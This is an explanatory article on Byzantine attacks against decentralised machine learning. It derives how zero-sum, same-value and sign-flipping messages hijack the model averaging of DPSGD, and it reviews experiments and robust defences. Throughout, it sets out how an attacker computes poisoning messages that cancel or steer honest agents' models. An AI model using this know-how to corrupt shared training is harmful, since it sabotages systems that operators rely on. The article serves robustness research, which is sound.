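# Zero-sum, same-value and sign-flipping attacks on decentralised learning

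## How decentralised learners average, and what one false message can do

Decentralised learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers without a central server. Each computer, or agent, keeps its own data and its own copy of the model, and exchanges copies with a few other agents, its neighbours. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, say a server is usually impractical in robot swarms and networks of self-driving cars. In other systems, engineers drop the server because it is a bottleneck or because the whole system stops when it fails. Yang et al. call a system with a server "distributed" and one without "decentralised", but warn that other authors use the two words interchangeably or the other way round.

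In decentralised learning, each agent repeatedly replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, then takes a training step on its own data. This works well when every message is true, but a false message gets the same weight as a true one. Researchers test decentralised systems with a few simple false messages: one that cancels the neighbours' models (the zero-sum attack), one constant vector (same-value), and the sender's true model reversed in sign and enlarged (sign-flipping). All three exploit the same weakness, which can be shown in one line of algebra once some notation is defined.

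### One round of training

The standard algorithm is decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent, or DPSGD. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) studied its speed, not its security. In a server-based system, the server has to communicate with every other machine, while in DPSGD each machine communicates only with its neighbours. In the paper's tests on up to 112 graphics processors, DPSGD ran up to ten times faster than the server-based version when the network was slow.

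They describe the network as a graph in which an edge joins two agents that can exchange messages. Each pair of agents i and j has a mixing weight Wᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly agent j's model affects agent i's. A weight of zero means no link. The weights an agent uses, including the one for its own model, sum to 1. Lian and colleagues also require Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ, which makes the weights "doubly stochastic", meaning that the weights given to each agent's model across the network also sum to 1. Averaging then leaves the network-wide mean of the models unchanged, so repeated averaging brings every agent to the plain mean rather than one weighted towards the best-connected agents.

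In each round, agent i does the following.

1. It draws a random training example, or a small batch, from its own data.
2. It computes the gradient gᵢ at its current model xᵢ. The gradient is the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest.
3. It fetches its neighbours' models and forms the weighted average of those and its own.
4. It subtracts the gradient, times a small step size γ, from that average.

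As a formula:

new xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ − γ gᵢ

An agent computes the gradient at its old model, not at the average, so it can do steps 2 and 3 at the same time. Lian and colleagues note that their convergence analysis still holds if an agent swaps the last two steps. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) uses that other order, taking the gradient step before exchanging and averaging. The order matters slightly to an attacker, as explained later.

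### What a Byzantine agent may do

The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which the generals of a Byzantine army, some of them traitors, try to agree by messenger on whether to attack a city. In computing, a Byzantine agent may send any message, through fault or malice. A machine that merely crashes is a much milder problem, because it stops sending messages and so doesn't mislead the others.

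Papers on learning usually assume a worst-case attacker. Peng, Li and Ling (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, assume that Byzantine agents are omniscient and may send arbitrary vectors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, define an omniscient attacker as one that knows the rule that combines the messages and what every other machine has sent. They also let the Byzantine machines work together. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prox-DBRO-VR*, add that a Byzantine agent can send different messages to different neighbours, whereas an honest agent sends them all the same model.

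A Byzantine agent falsifies only its own messages. It does not change honest agents' data, their mixing weights, or what they send one another. Peng and colleagues also assume that the honest agents remain connected through honest links alone. Otherwise, an honest agent could have only Byzantine neighbours, and it could then do no better than learn from its own data.

The proofs assume the worst case, an omniscient attacker, because a defence that withstands one also withstands a weaker attacker. This assumption is a poor guide to what an attack requires, since some standard attacks need knowledge of every model the victim receives and others need none.

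### Sending models and sending gradients

Much of the early work on Byzantine machines concerns systems with a server. The server sends the current model to every worker. Each worker computes a gradient at that model on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the gradients and takes one step. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *RSA* that all workers then compute at the same point, so there are no differing copies of the model to keep together. In a decentralised network, every agent holds a slightly different model. Peng and colleagues observe that the agents' gradients therefore follow different distributions even when their data follow the same distribution, which removes the theoretical justification for defences that expect honest gradients to cluster around one true value.

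The two arrangements also differ in how much a false message changes the model. The server multiplies the average gradient by the step size before applying it to the model. With a step size of 0.01 and an averaging weight of 0.1, adding 1 to one coordinate of a gradient therefore moves that coordinate of the model by 0.001. Decentralised learners average the models directly, so adding 1 to one coordinate of a model with the same weight moves the victim's average by 0.1, a hundred times as much. An average gradient of zero leaves the server's model unchanged for that round, whereas an average model of zero erases everything learned so far.

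So an attack with the same name can do different damage in the two settings. A result from a server experiment is at most a hint about what happens when agents exchange models.

### How one neighbour sets the average

Take one honest agent, the victim, and split its average in two. The honest part, h, is the weighted sum of its own model and its honest neighbours' models. The rest comes from its Byzantine neighbours. If there is just one, with weight w and message z, then

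average = h + w z

Suppose that the attacker wants this average to equal some target u, which can be any vector whatever. The message to send is

z = (u − h) / w

Substituting it gives h + w·(u − h)/w = h + u − h = u. The proof assumes only that w is not zero and that the attacker knows h and w. It holds for any number of honest neighbours, however good their models are.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that when a server combines gradients with a linear rule, a single Byzantine worker can make the rule return any vector. A linear rule here is any rule that multiplies each message by a fixed non-zero number and adds up the results, so choosing different non-zero weights does not help. They note that the server could give the Byzantine worker a weight of zero, but it would first have to identify that worker. The lemma holds whatever the vectors represent, so it also applies to averages of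 models. Ye and colleagues state the decentralised version: one Byzantine neighbour can arbitrarily manipulate the result of weighted averaging, and its influence can spread through the neighbours to the models of all agents. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, describe the same weakness in a system where agents average auxiliary variables, rather than models or gradients, to coordinate a shared resource such as the output of power stations.

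With several Byzantine neighbours, the useful quantity is their total weight in the victim's average. Call this the Byzantine weight, β. The honest weights then sum to 1 − β, and m = h/(1 − β) is the average that the victim would get from honest models alone. If all the Byzantine neighbours send the same z, the victim's average is

(1 − β) m + β z = m + β (z − m)

The false message moves the average away from m by a fraction β of the message's distance from m. To move the average by a given distance, the attacker has to place the message 1/β times as far from m. A small β therefore gives no protection against an attacker who can send numbers of any size.

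Suppose the victim averages ten models with equal weights of 0.1: its own, eight from honest neighbours and one from a Byzantine neighbour. Suppose also that each model is a single number and every honest model equals 1. The honest part of the average is then 0.9, β is 0.1, and a Byzantine message z makes the average 0.9 + 0.1z. A truthful message of 1 gives an average of 1. The attacker can set the average to 2 by sending 11, to −1 by sending −19, or to 100 by sending 991. In each case the message is ten times as far from 1 as the target is. If one of the eight honest neighbours turned Byzantine as well, β would be 0.2, and both attackers could send 6 to bring the average to 2.

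A 991 among nine 1s would be easy to notice. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the server case, where the required false gradient grows with the number of workers and so becomes easier to detect. However, plain averaging contains no check, and adding one means giving up the linear rule. A harmful message can also be small. In the example, a message of 1.5 moves the average to 1.05, and the attacker can send another such message in every following round.

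Exact control is also harder than the short proof suggests. The honest part h depends on the models that the victim receives in the current round, so the attacker must have all of them before sending z, including those from agents it has no link to. If the victim averages last, as in the version of Ye and colleagues, it ends the round exactly at u. If it subtracts its gradient step after averaging, as in the version of Lian and colleagues, it ends at u − γg, so an attacker who wants it to end exactly at u must also know g and send (u + γg − h)/w. One message generally cannot bring two victims' averages to u, because their honest parts and weights differ. A Byzantine agent can bring both to u by sending each victim a different message.

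An attacker can do without much of this knowledge if it keeps sending the same message. Yang and colleagues consider agents that average without training, and a "lazy" Byzantine agent that sends the same vector in every round. All the agents end up at that vector. If a second lazy agent sends a different vector, the agents never agree.

Yang and colleagues also tested a crude attack during training. They linked 20 agents at random, trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits, and had two of the agents send random numbers between −1 and 0 in place of every model coordinate. Plain averaging broke down completely, though the numbers were small and did not depend on what the honest agents had sent. Methods that filter the incoming models stayed close to their attack-free accuracy. Yang and colleagues picked this attack after comparing several strategies on the same set-up, so the result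 does not show that any random fault would cause such a collapse.

### Two test beds

Most detailed comparisons of the three standard attacks come from two small experiments with almost the same learning task. Both train softmax regression on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. Softmax regression is a linear classifier that uses one weight vector per digit to compute a score from the image's 784 pixels, then turns the ten scores into probabilities. The model has 7,840 weights. Both experiments add the same mild penalty on large weights and compute gradients on batches of 32 images.

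Li and colleagues ran their experiments in 2018 with one server and 20 workers, all processes on a single desktop computer. The workers send gradients under ordinary stochastic gradient descent and the robust rules used for comparison, but send models under RSA, Li and colleagues' own method. Either four or eight workers are Byzantine. The server weights all gradients equally, so β is 0.2 with four Byzantine workers and 0.4 with eight.

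In 2020, Peng and colleagues moved the task to a network without a server. They used 30 agents that exchange models, linked each pair with probability 0.7, and checked that the honest agents stayed connected. In the main tests, three agents were Byzantine. For DPSGD, they gave all neighbours equal weight. On average, an honest agent has about 20 neighbours, of which about two are Byzantine. If it gives its own model the same weight as each neighbour's, β is roughly 0.1, as in the ten-weight example, but this varies between agents. About a third of the honest agents should have all three Byzantine agents as neighbours, and fewer than 3 per cent should have none.

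In their basic tests, both groups split the training images at random, so every agent saw all ten digits. In a harder test, each agent held images of only one digit, with two workers per digit in the server experiment and three agents per digit in the network experiment.

Both groups tuned the competing methods' step sizes by hand, which is fair to the competitors, but they also changed their own methods' settings between attacks. Peng and colleagues used a penalty parameter of 0.001 against zero-sum attacks, 0.01 against same-value attacks and 0.0022 against sign-flipping attacks. An operator who does not know which attack is coming could not do that, so the curves probably make the proposed methods look somewhat better than they are. The failures of plain averaging are less doubtful, because DPSGD failed even with its best step size.

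### Accuracy, optimality gap and consensus error

Accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly. Guessing among ten digits gives an accuracy of about 0.1. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of the server's model. A decentralised network has no server model, so Peng and colleagues picked one honest agent at random and tested its copy. The result describes the network only if the copies are alike.

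This is why researchers also measure the consensus error, which is how far apart the honest agents' models are. It is often calculated as the average squared distance between each honest model and the mean of the honest models. Peng and colleagues report the variance of the honest models for this purpose. The consensus error is zero when all the honest models are identical, even if they are all useless.

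The optimality gap is the current model's training loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach, with both losses computed only on honest agents' data. Li and colleagues exclude Byzantine workers' data because those workers can always withhold it, so no method could be expected to fit it too. Accuracy depends only on which digit gets the highest score, while the loss also depends on how large the scores are, so the gap can show damage that accuracy does not. The results for the two test beds don't include the gap. Hu and colleagues report it in a later series of experiments on a sparse version of softmax regression, and their results under an attack with random Gaussian noise show how much the three measures can diverge. The figures are for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data.

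| Method | Accuracy | Optimality gap | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMGT-SAGA (no defence) | 0.58 | 37 | 32,000 |
| Prox-BRIDGE-K (keeps one received model and drops the rest) | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| Prox-Peng (sign-penalty method) | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.084 |

The undefended method's gap of 37 shows much more damage than its accuracy does. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, so by this measure the model is far worse than one that has learned nothing. The cause is confidently wrong predictions, very large weights, or both. Of the two defended methods, Prox-BRIDGE-K produces the worse model, although its agents agree about forty times more closely than those under Prox-Peng.

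## Zero-sum attacks: cancelling what the neighbours say

In a zero-sum attack, a Byzantine agent sends a victim the vector that cancels the models of the victim's honest neighbours. The victim's average then contains only its own model multiplied by the weight it gives itself, so it learns nothing from the network in that round. The attack uses the control formula from the previous section with this weighted model as the target.

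### From gradients to models

The idea appears in the 2018 paper by Li and colleagues as one of two examples of how a single worker can ruin learning with a server. (The other is an infinite gradient.) The Byzantine worker adds up the gradients of all the other workers and sends the sum with its sign reversed. If there are n workers and the last one is Byzantine, it sends

false gradient = −(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ₋₁)

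The server adds up all n gradients and gets zero, so its update contains only the penalty on large weights, which the server computes itself. In the test bed of Li and colleagues, that penalty is (0.01/2)‖x‖², with gradient 0.01x, so one round with step size γ multiplies the model by 1 − 0.01γ. At a step size of 0.01, the model shrinks by one ten-thousandth per round and would need about 23,000 rounds to lose nine tenths of its size, so it effectively stops where it is. Li and colleagues used this example to explain why ordinary gradient descent needs a defence, and ran the main paper's experiments with other attacks.

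Peng and colleagues used the same idea against agents that exchange models. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, credit Peng and Ling with the attack and describe it as an exception, since most work had not considered attacks that exploit who has a link to whom. The zero-sum attack does so because the attacker has to work out a separate sum for each victim's neighbourhood. If the victim has B Byzantine neighbours, each of them sends it

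z = −(1/B) Σⱼ xⱼ

where the sum runs over the victim's honest neighbours. The B false messages together equal minus the sum of the honest ones, so everything the victim receives adds up to zero.

A victim doesn't simply add up its messages, though. It multiplies each one by a mixing weight first, so this formula cancels the neighbours exactly only when they all have the same weight. They did in the DPSGD test of Peng and colleagues. Hu and colleagues give a version for unequal weights:

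z = −(1/(B w)) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight victim i gives to honest neighbour j, and w is the weight it gives to the Byzantine neighbour sending z. The victim multiplies z by w, so w cancels, and each attacker removes 1/B of what the honest neighbours contribute.

The correction can make a large difference. Suppose that a victim assigns a weight of 0.1 to itself, 0.105 to each of eight honest neighbours and 0.06 to one Byzantine neighbour, and that all honest models equal 1. The unweighted formula gives z = −8, which cancels only 0.48 of the honest neighbours' 0.84 and leaves an average of 0.46. The weighted formula gives z = −14, which cancels all 0.84 and leaves an average of 0.1. The unweighted formula can also overshoot. If the Byzantine neighbour has a weight of 0.18 and the eight honest ones 0.09 each, z = −8 makes the average −0.62.

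### What remains of the victim's model

Both formulas agree when there are ten equal weights of 0.1, as in the previous section's example. The eight honest neighbours contribute 0.8 and the attacker sends −8, which contributes −0.8, so only the victim's own 0.1 remains. If one more neighbour turned Byzantine, the two attackers would send −3.5 each and the same 0.1 would remain, so plain averaging is no safer with one attacker than with several.

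Write a for the weight that the victim gives to its own model. After the cancellation, the DPSGD update reduces to

new x = a x − γ g

Without the gradient, a model of 1 would shrink to 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001. But the victim also takes a gradient step on its own data in every round, and the zero-sum message does nothing to remove it. After t rounds from a starting model x₀,

x = aᵗ x₀ − γ (g₁ + a g₂ + a² g₃ + …)

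where g₁ is now the most recent gradient, g₂ the one before it, and so on. The first term soon vanishes. Only the last few gradients count in the bracket, and once the model has settled they are all roughly the same vector g. (Small random batches make them jitter a little.) The bracket then adds up to g/(1 − a), and the model settles at

x = −γ g / (1 − a)

For a = 0.1 this is −1.11γg, or about one gradient step away from zero. Halving the step size γ roughly halves the model's distance from zero. The claim that the attack drives the models to zero is therefore an approximation, but a good one when γ is small.

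If the agent takes its gradient step before averaging, as in the version of Ye and colleagues, the averaging also shrinks the newest gradient step. The model then settles at −aγg/(1 − a), ten times closer to zero in the example. Hu and colleagues say the attack aims to make the honest agents' models zero at every iteration. That description would be exact if agents averaged only their neighbours' models, and the DPSGD update as Hu and colleagues write it does leave out the agent's own model. In the original algorithm of Lian and colleagues, an agent includes its own model, so part of that model remains in the average.

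The same update has another reading that makes the damage easier to judge. Suppose that an agent trained alone, without any neighbours, but added a penalty (c/2)‖x‖² to its loss, with c = (1 − a)/γ. A gradient step on this sum would give

x − γ(g + c x) = x − γ g − (1 − a) x = a x − γ g

which is exactly the victim's update. So the attack does two things at once: it cuts the victim off from everybody else's data, and it imposes a very strong penalty on large weights. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, c is 90. The penalty that Peng and colleagues chose for their test bed has c = 0.01, so the attack makes it about 9,000 times stronger.

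An agent can weaken the attack by giving itself more weight, but the increase has to be large. At a = 0.5 and the same step size, c is still 50. Even at a = 0.99, where the agent hardly learns from its neighbours, c is 1, a hundred times the intended penalty. At a = 1 the attack has no effect because the agent ignores all messages.

### What the attacker has to know and send

To compute z, the attacker needs the current model of every honest neighbour of the victim, including those it has no link to. For the weighted version, it also needs the victim's mixing weights. If there are several attackers, each must know how many other attackers are neighbours of the victim, because they divide the work. The attacker does not need the victim's own model or gradient.

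Some of this knowledge is easy to approximate because honest agents' models are often close together. The attacker can use a model it receives through the normal protocol in place of those it cannot see. If that model is 2 per cent too small, 0.016 of the neighbours' 0.8 in the running example remains uncancelled.

Models from the previous round can work too. Suppose that all honest models are equal, every honest agent has the same ten weights, and the attacker always sends −8 times last round's model. Leaving out the gradient, each victim's model follows

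new x = 0.9 x − 0.8 (previous x)

The solution swings between positive and negative values, and the swings shrink by about 11 per cent per round. They take roughly 60 rounds to fall to a thousandth of their starting size, compared with three rounds for an attacker with current models. Training typically runs for thousands of rounds, so the delay would offer little protection. When the gradient is put back, the solution still settles at −γg/(1 − a). This is a calculation for a highly idealised network, not an experimental result, but it suggests that an attacker could succeed with much less than complete knowledge.

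The size of the message is a bigger problem for the attacker. When the honest models are nearly equal, the message is about as long as an honest model multiplied by the ratio of the honest neighbours' total weight to the Byzantine weight, which is 8 in the running example. In the 2020 network, an average honest agent has about 18 honest neighbours and two Byzantine ones, so a typical message is about nine times as long as an honest model and points the opposite way. Comparing incoming messages with each other would reveal this. A fixed upper limit on size would help much less, because the false messages shrink along with the models. In the running example they would be −8, −0.8 and −0.08 in successive rounds, again ignoring the gradient.

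The attacker also has to send each victim a different message. Because Byzantine agents can do this, He and colleagues conclude that their share of the network matters less than the weight they have with honest agents. But when agents communicate by radio, everyone in range may receive the same transmission. Secure broadcast protocols can also guarantee that all honest agents receive identical copies if every agent can reach every other, but He and colleagues note that these protocols are not available on networks with missing links. Digital signatures are an alternative, but every agent would have to know every other agent's identity, and communication would grow with the square of the number of agents.

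How much would it help to force attackers to broadcast? Take the 2020 network with equal weights, and suppose that every honest agent has 18 honest neighbours and a current model of 1. All three attackers broadcast −9. The outcome depends on how many of them the victim has as neighbours:

| Byzantine neighbours | Share of honest agents | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.50 |
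| 2 | 44% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 34% | −0.36 |

Few of these averages are close to zero, but the positive and negative ones mostly cancel, so their mean is about 0.02. Another round of averaging among the honest agents would therefore bring them near zero anyway. So in a dense network like this one, a broadcast rule would probably make the attack less exact without stopping it. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested this case, since both let the attacker send each victim a separate message.

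The top row of the table contains the agents that receive no false messages. With three attackers and a link probability of 0.7, an honest agent has no link to any attacker with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, so on average this happens to fewer than one of the 27 honest agents. Such an agent is still harmed, because its honest neighbours are victims and send it their true models, which are nearly zero. Its average is *a* times its own model plus almost nothing, as if the attacker had cancelled its neighbours' models directly.

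In sparser networks, the models of agents that are not attacked directly would take longer to shrink. If ten honest agents all average each other with weights of 0.1 and only one is a victim, averaging with the victim's near-zero model shrinks the other nine models by about a tenth per round. Those models settle at roughly ten times the size they would have if every agent were attacked, which is still proportional to the step size. The shrinkage eventually reaches the whole network as long as honest links connect every agent to some victim.

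### The 2020 experiment

Peng and colleagues ran the attack in their network of 30 agents, three of them Byzantine. DPSGD failed, but their own sign-penalty method withstood the attack, as did ByRDiE-S and BRIDGE-S, which use a trimmed mean. In each coordinate, an agent drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.

They then increased the share of Byzantine agents, but to no more than half, because the two trimmed-mean methods require an honest majority. They report that performance fell only slightly. They kept the penalty parameter and step size of their own method fixed in this series, which makes it a fairer test than the comparisons between attacks.

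The attack changes as the number of attackers grows. Three attackers send only a few false messages, each with a large norm. When 14 of the 30 nodes are attackers, a victim has about as many Byzantine neighbours as honest ones, so each false message is about as large as an honest model and much harder to recognise by size. It is also nearly a plain sign-flipped model. (A sign-flipping attack can likewise cancel the neighbours exactly if the attacker happens to enlarge its model by the right factor.) The robust methods lost little even with 14 attackers, which is mildly encouraging.

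### Perfect agreement on a useless model

Hu and colleagues give exact figures for a similar network, with 25 honest agents and five Byzantine ones. They used the weighted formula and gave each agent 2,000 of the 60,000 training images. Three of their ten methods, NIDS, PMGT-SAGA and PMGT-LSVRG, rely on weighted averaging without a defence. The two PMGT methods average several times per step and use variance reduction, which makes gradients from small batches less noisy. The results after 150 epochs follow.

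| Method | How agents combine models | Accuracy | Optimality gap | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIDS | weighted averaging | 0.098 | 2.0245 | 0 |
| PMGT-LSVRG | repeated weighted averaging | 0.6812 | 1.9230 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| PMGT-SAGA | repeated weighted averaging | 0.6812 | 1.9228 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Prox-BRIDGE-K | keep one received model | 0.8653 | 0.217 | 0.0019 |
| Prox-Peng | sign penalty | 0.8789 | 0.271 | 93 |
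| Prox-BRIDGE-M | median of each coordinate | 0.8918 | 0.158 | 0.0012 |
| Prox-BRIDGE-T | trimmed mean | 0.8965 | 0.149 | 0.0012 |
| Prox-GeoMed | point with the smallest total distance to all messages | 0.8999 | 0.124 | 0.0038 |
| Prox-DBRO-LSVRG | penalty on differences, variance reduction | 0.9137 | 0.051 | 4.5 |
| Prox-DBRO-SAGA | penalty on differences, variance reduction | 0.9155 | 0.038 | 0.043 |

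The NIDS agents agree perfectly and classify fewer than one image in ten correctly. The most likely explanation is that every agent's model is all zeros. This is an inference, since Hu and colleagues report the three measures and not the weights, but it fits the figures well. An all-zero model gives all ten digits the same score. Software that breaks ties in favour of the first class will then always predict 0, which is correct for 980 of the 10,000 test images, an accuracy of exactly 0.098.

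Accuracy alone cannot show whether the agents' weights are zero, because any model that always answers 0 has the same accuracy, however large its weights. The gap between the agents' loss and the lowest possible loss is better evidence. An all-zero model has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3026, so a gap of 2.0245 would put the lowest possible loss at about 0.28, which is believable for a linear classifier on these images. The agents did not start at zero either, since Hu and colleagues started all methods from random weights.

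The NIDS agents did badly even though each gave its own model at least half the weight. NIDS has a setting that controls how much weight an agent moves from its neighbours to itself. Hu and colleagues kept this setting fixed, and point out that a small enough value would stop communication altogether. An agent that had ignored its neighbours and trained only on its own 2,000 images would almost certainly have done far better than 0.098.

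Under the derivation for DPSGD, the consensus error should be small but not exactly zero, because agents with different images have slightly different gradients and should settle at slightly different points. An implementation that left the agent's own model out of the average would explain the exact zero. Rounding might also explain it, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

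Close agreement between agents is a bad sign under a zero-sum attack. Agents in honest training agree because they have pooled what they learned, but here they agree because they have all lost it and their models are all close to zero. Hu and colleagues also conclude that a method may be more susceptible to this attack if its consensus error is much smaller than that of the robust methods. Prox-Peng's agents, by contrast, disagree more than any others in the table, with a consensus error of 93, but still reach an accuracy of 0.88. If that error is an average squared distance, it amounts to a typical difference of about 0.1 in each of the 7,840 weights, which is evidently too small to change most answers.

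The two PMGT methods classify 68 per cent of the images correctly, although their gaps are only about 0.1 smaller than that of NIDS, which by this measure means they have learned almost nothing. This is possible because shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change which digit scores highest. If one digit scores 5 and the other nine score 0, the model gives that digit a probability of about 0.94. With weights a thousand times smaller, the score is 0.005 and the probability is barely above 0.1, but the answer is the same. The loss of such a model is close to ln 10, but its accuracy is unchanged unless the weights are exactly zero, which makes all the scores equal.

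In the derivation above, the surviving model points against the gradient at zero. For softmax regression, this means that the weight vector for each digit is proportional to the average image of that digit minus the average of all images, if the digits are equally common. Even a nearly zero model then ranks the digits by how closely an image resembles the average image of each, which is crude but much better than guessing. Both PMGT methods reach exactly 0.6812, which suggests that their models point in almost the same direction, possibly this one.

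The method depends on each agent having images of all ten digits. An agent with only images of sevens would end up with a model that labels every image a 7, because the attack stops it from learning the other digits from its neighbours. Neither group reports a zero-sum experiment with data divided by digit, but accuracy should fall much further in that case.

The PMGT results don't entirely fit the derivation. PMGT-SAGA ran with a step size of 0.01 and PMGT-LSVRG with 0.001. If the models' distance from zero were proportional to the step size, as it is for DPSGD, the PMGT-LSVRG models should be much closer to zero, with a gap of about 2.01. Both gaps are 1.92. The consensus errors do differ by a factor of 100, as expected for a squared distance when the step sizes differ by a factor of ten. So the step size seems to have determined how far apart the agents were, but not how far their models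 were from zero. The derivation covers one round of averaging per gradient step, and the PMGT methods do more than that, so it is at best a rough guide to them.

The seven robust methods all reached accuracies between 0.87 and 0.92, which is good evidence that they withstand the zero-sum message but weaker evidence that they are secure. Hu and colleagues computed the message from the weights of a weighted average, so it cancels the neighbours' models only if the victim combines models that way. To an agent using a median or a trimmed mean, the message is just an unusually long vector pointing the wrong way. An attacker who knew which rule the agent used would use a different attack, such as the dissensus attack of He and colleagues, which applies the same cancelling arithmetic to disrupt the victim's agreement with its neighbours.

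## Same-value attacks: pushing one constant vector

A zero-sum attacker has to know the models of its victim's neighbours. A same-value attacker needs to know only how many numbers a model contains. In every round, each Byzantine agent sends

z = c **1**

where **1** is the vector with a 1 in every coordinate and c is a constant. Li and colleagues and Peng and colleagues set c to 100, and Hu and colleagues set it to 1,000. The attackers need no training data and can ignore every message they receive. They also send all their victims the same vector, so forcing them to broadcast would make no difference.

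Experiments with this attack seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues found that a server that simply averages gradients still learns under it, while Peng and colleagues found that DPSGD, which averages models, fails. Both used the same learning task and the same constant.

### How the constant takes over

Take the running example again, with ten equal weights of 0.1 and honest models that all equal 1, and suppose that every honest agent has one Byzantine neighbour. With c = 100, the first average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The next rounds repeat the same step from the new value:

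| Round | Left of the honest model | Added by the attacker | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 19 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 27.1 | 27.8 |
| 44 | 0.01 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

In general, leaving out the gradient, a starting model x₀ becomes after t rounds

x = (1 − β)ᵗ x₀ + (1 − (1 − β)ᵗ) c **1**

The learned part of each model shrinks by a factor of 1 − β per round, and the constant replaces it. A larger c moves the models further, but the rate of replacement depends only on β.

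With the gradient put back, the models stop slightly short of the constant. If all honest agents have the same β and roughly the same gradient g, they settle at

x = c **1** − γ g / β

which for β = 0.1 is ten gradient steps away from the attacker's vector.

The attack also reaches agents with no Byzantine neighbour, but more slowly. If ten honest agents average one another's vectors and only one of them has a Byzantine neighbour, the group takes about 70 rounds to get halfway to the constant, instead of seven.

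Yang and colleagues' "lazy" agent does the same thing to agents that average without training. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, proved that this can also happen to agents that train. If one agent holds its value fixed, all the others converge to that value, whatever their own data, provided that there is a path from the fixed agent to every other agent, through any number of relays, and that the step size shrinks to zero. The step size matters because the remaining distance in the formula above, γg/β, goes to zero as γ does.

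The proof depends on how influence adds up over many rounds. Repeated averaging brings the agents to a weighted mean of all the models, where each agent's weight depends on how much of its influence lasts. An agent that ignores the other agents' models loses none of its influence, so it ends up with all the weight. Sundaram and Gharesifard compare it to a "stubborn" agent.

The same argument holds when the fixed vector's coordinates are not all equal. An attacker could keep sending a model trained on false labels, which would look far less odd than 7,840 copies of the number 100. The control formula from the first section puts a victim at any target in one round, but it requires full knowledge of the incoming models. An attacker that sends the same vector every round can bring the whole network close to the same target in a few dozen rounds with no knowledge at all.

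Sundaram and Gharesifard also show that the problem is not limited to plain averaging, since no algorithm can both always find the best shared model when everyone is honest and withstand every attack. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) states a stronger result, that a single adversary can steer all agents to any value and remain undetected if the algorithm always finds the best shared model. An agent's data are private, so the others cannot tell an attacker from an honest agent with unusual data.

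Peng and colleagues tested the same-value attack on a 30-agent network with intermittent links. Each link worked in a given round with probability 0.01 in one version and 0.005 in another, so an average honest agent received a message from a Byzantine neighbour about once every 50 or 100 rounds, respectively. Their sign-penalty method was almost as accurate as on the fixed network, though the agents' models agreed less closely. Plain averaging would benefit less from rare contact. If an agent averages its own model equally with those it receives, and in some round it receives only an attacker's message, β is 0.5 for that round and that message moves every model weight about halfway to 100.

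### Why softmax regression can survive

Li and colleagues put the survival of server-based training down to the "special structure of softmax regression", and leave it at that. The structure is easy to write out. For an image v, a model with one weight vector xⱼ per digit gives digit m the probability

exp(xₘ · v) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · v)

Adding the same vector a to all ten weight vectors multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(a · v), which cancels. The probabilities therefore do not change, and neither do the answers or the loss on any image.

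The same-value message is a shift of this kind. The all-one vector with 7,840 coordinates consists of ten identical blocks of 784, one per digit, so adding a multiple of it raises every digit's score by the same amount. The loss is flat in that direction, so the honest gradients do not counteract the shift, and only the penalty on large weights does.

With a server, the attack therefore produces a drift that the classifier never notices. Write ḡ for the average honest gradient. The update is

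new x = x − γ [ (1 − β) ḡ + β c **1** + 0.01 x ]

With four of the 20 workers Byzantine, β is 0.2, and the middle term lowers every weight by 20γ per round. The weights would stop falling only at −2,000, where the penalty balances the push. But the differences between the digits' weights, which determine the answers, follow ordinary gradient descent with ḡ scaled by 0.8. This is equivalent to training without attackers, using a step size of 0.8γ and a penalty of 0.0125 instead of 0.01. With eight Byzantine workers, the equivalent step size is 0.6γ and the penalty is 0.0167. Neither change should do much harm, which agrees with what Li and colleagues observed.

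Model exchange is different because averaging also shrinks the learned part. Split each honest model into a multiple of **1** and a remainder ℓ, which holds what the agents have learned. The multiple of **1** is again invisible to the classifier. If all honest agents hold the same model, the remainder follows

new ℓ = (1 − β) ℓ − γ (g + 0.01 ℓ)

The factor 1 − β acts like an additional weight penalty of strength β/γ, by the same algebra as for the zero-sum attack. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the strength is 10, a thousand times the intended 0.01. The same constant that barely affects a server-based learner therefore removes most of the magnitude of a decentralised learner's weights.

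That explains the direction of the disagreement between the two experiments, but probably not all of it. Under a zero-sum attack the corresponding penalty is 90, and two undefended methods still classified 68 per cent of the images correctly, because shrinking a model does not change which digit scores highest. The same-value attack shrinks the models less and still lets the honest agents learn from one another. This suggests that DPSGD should have lost accuracy without collapsing. A larger step size would have helped it further, because the additional penalty is only 0.33 at γ = 0.3. Peng and colleagues do not give the step size they used for DPSGD.

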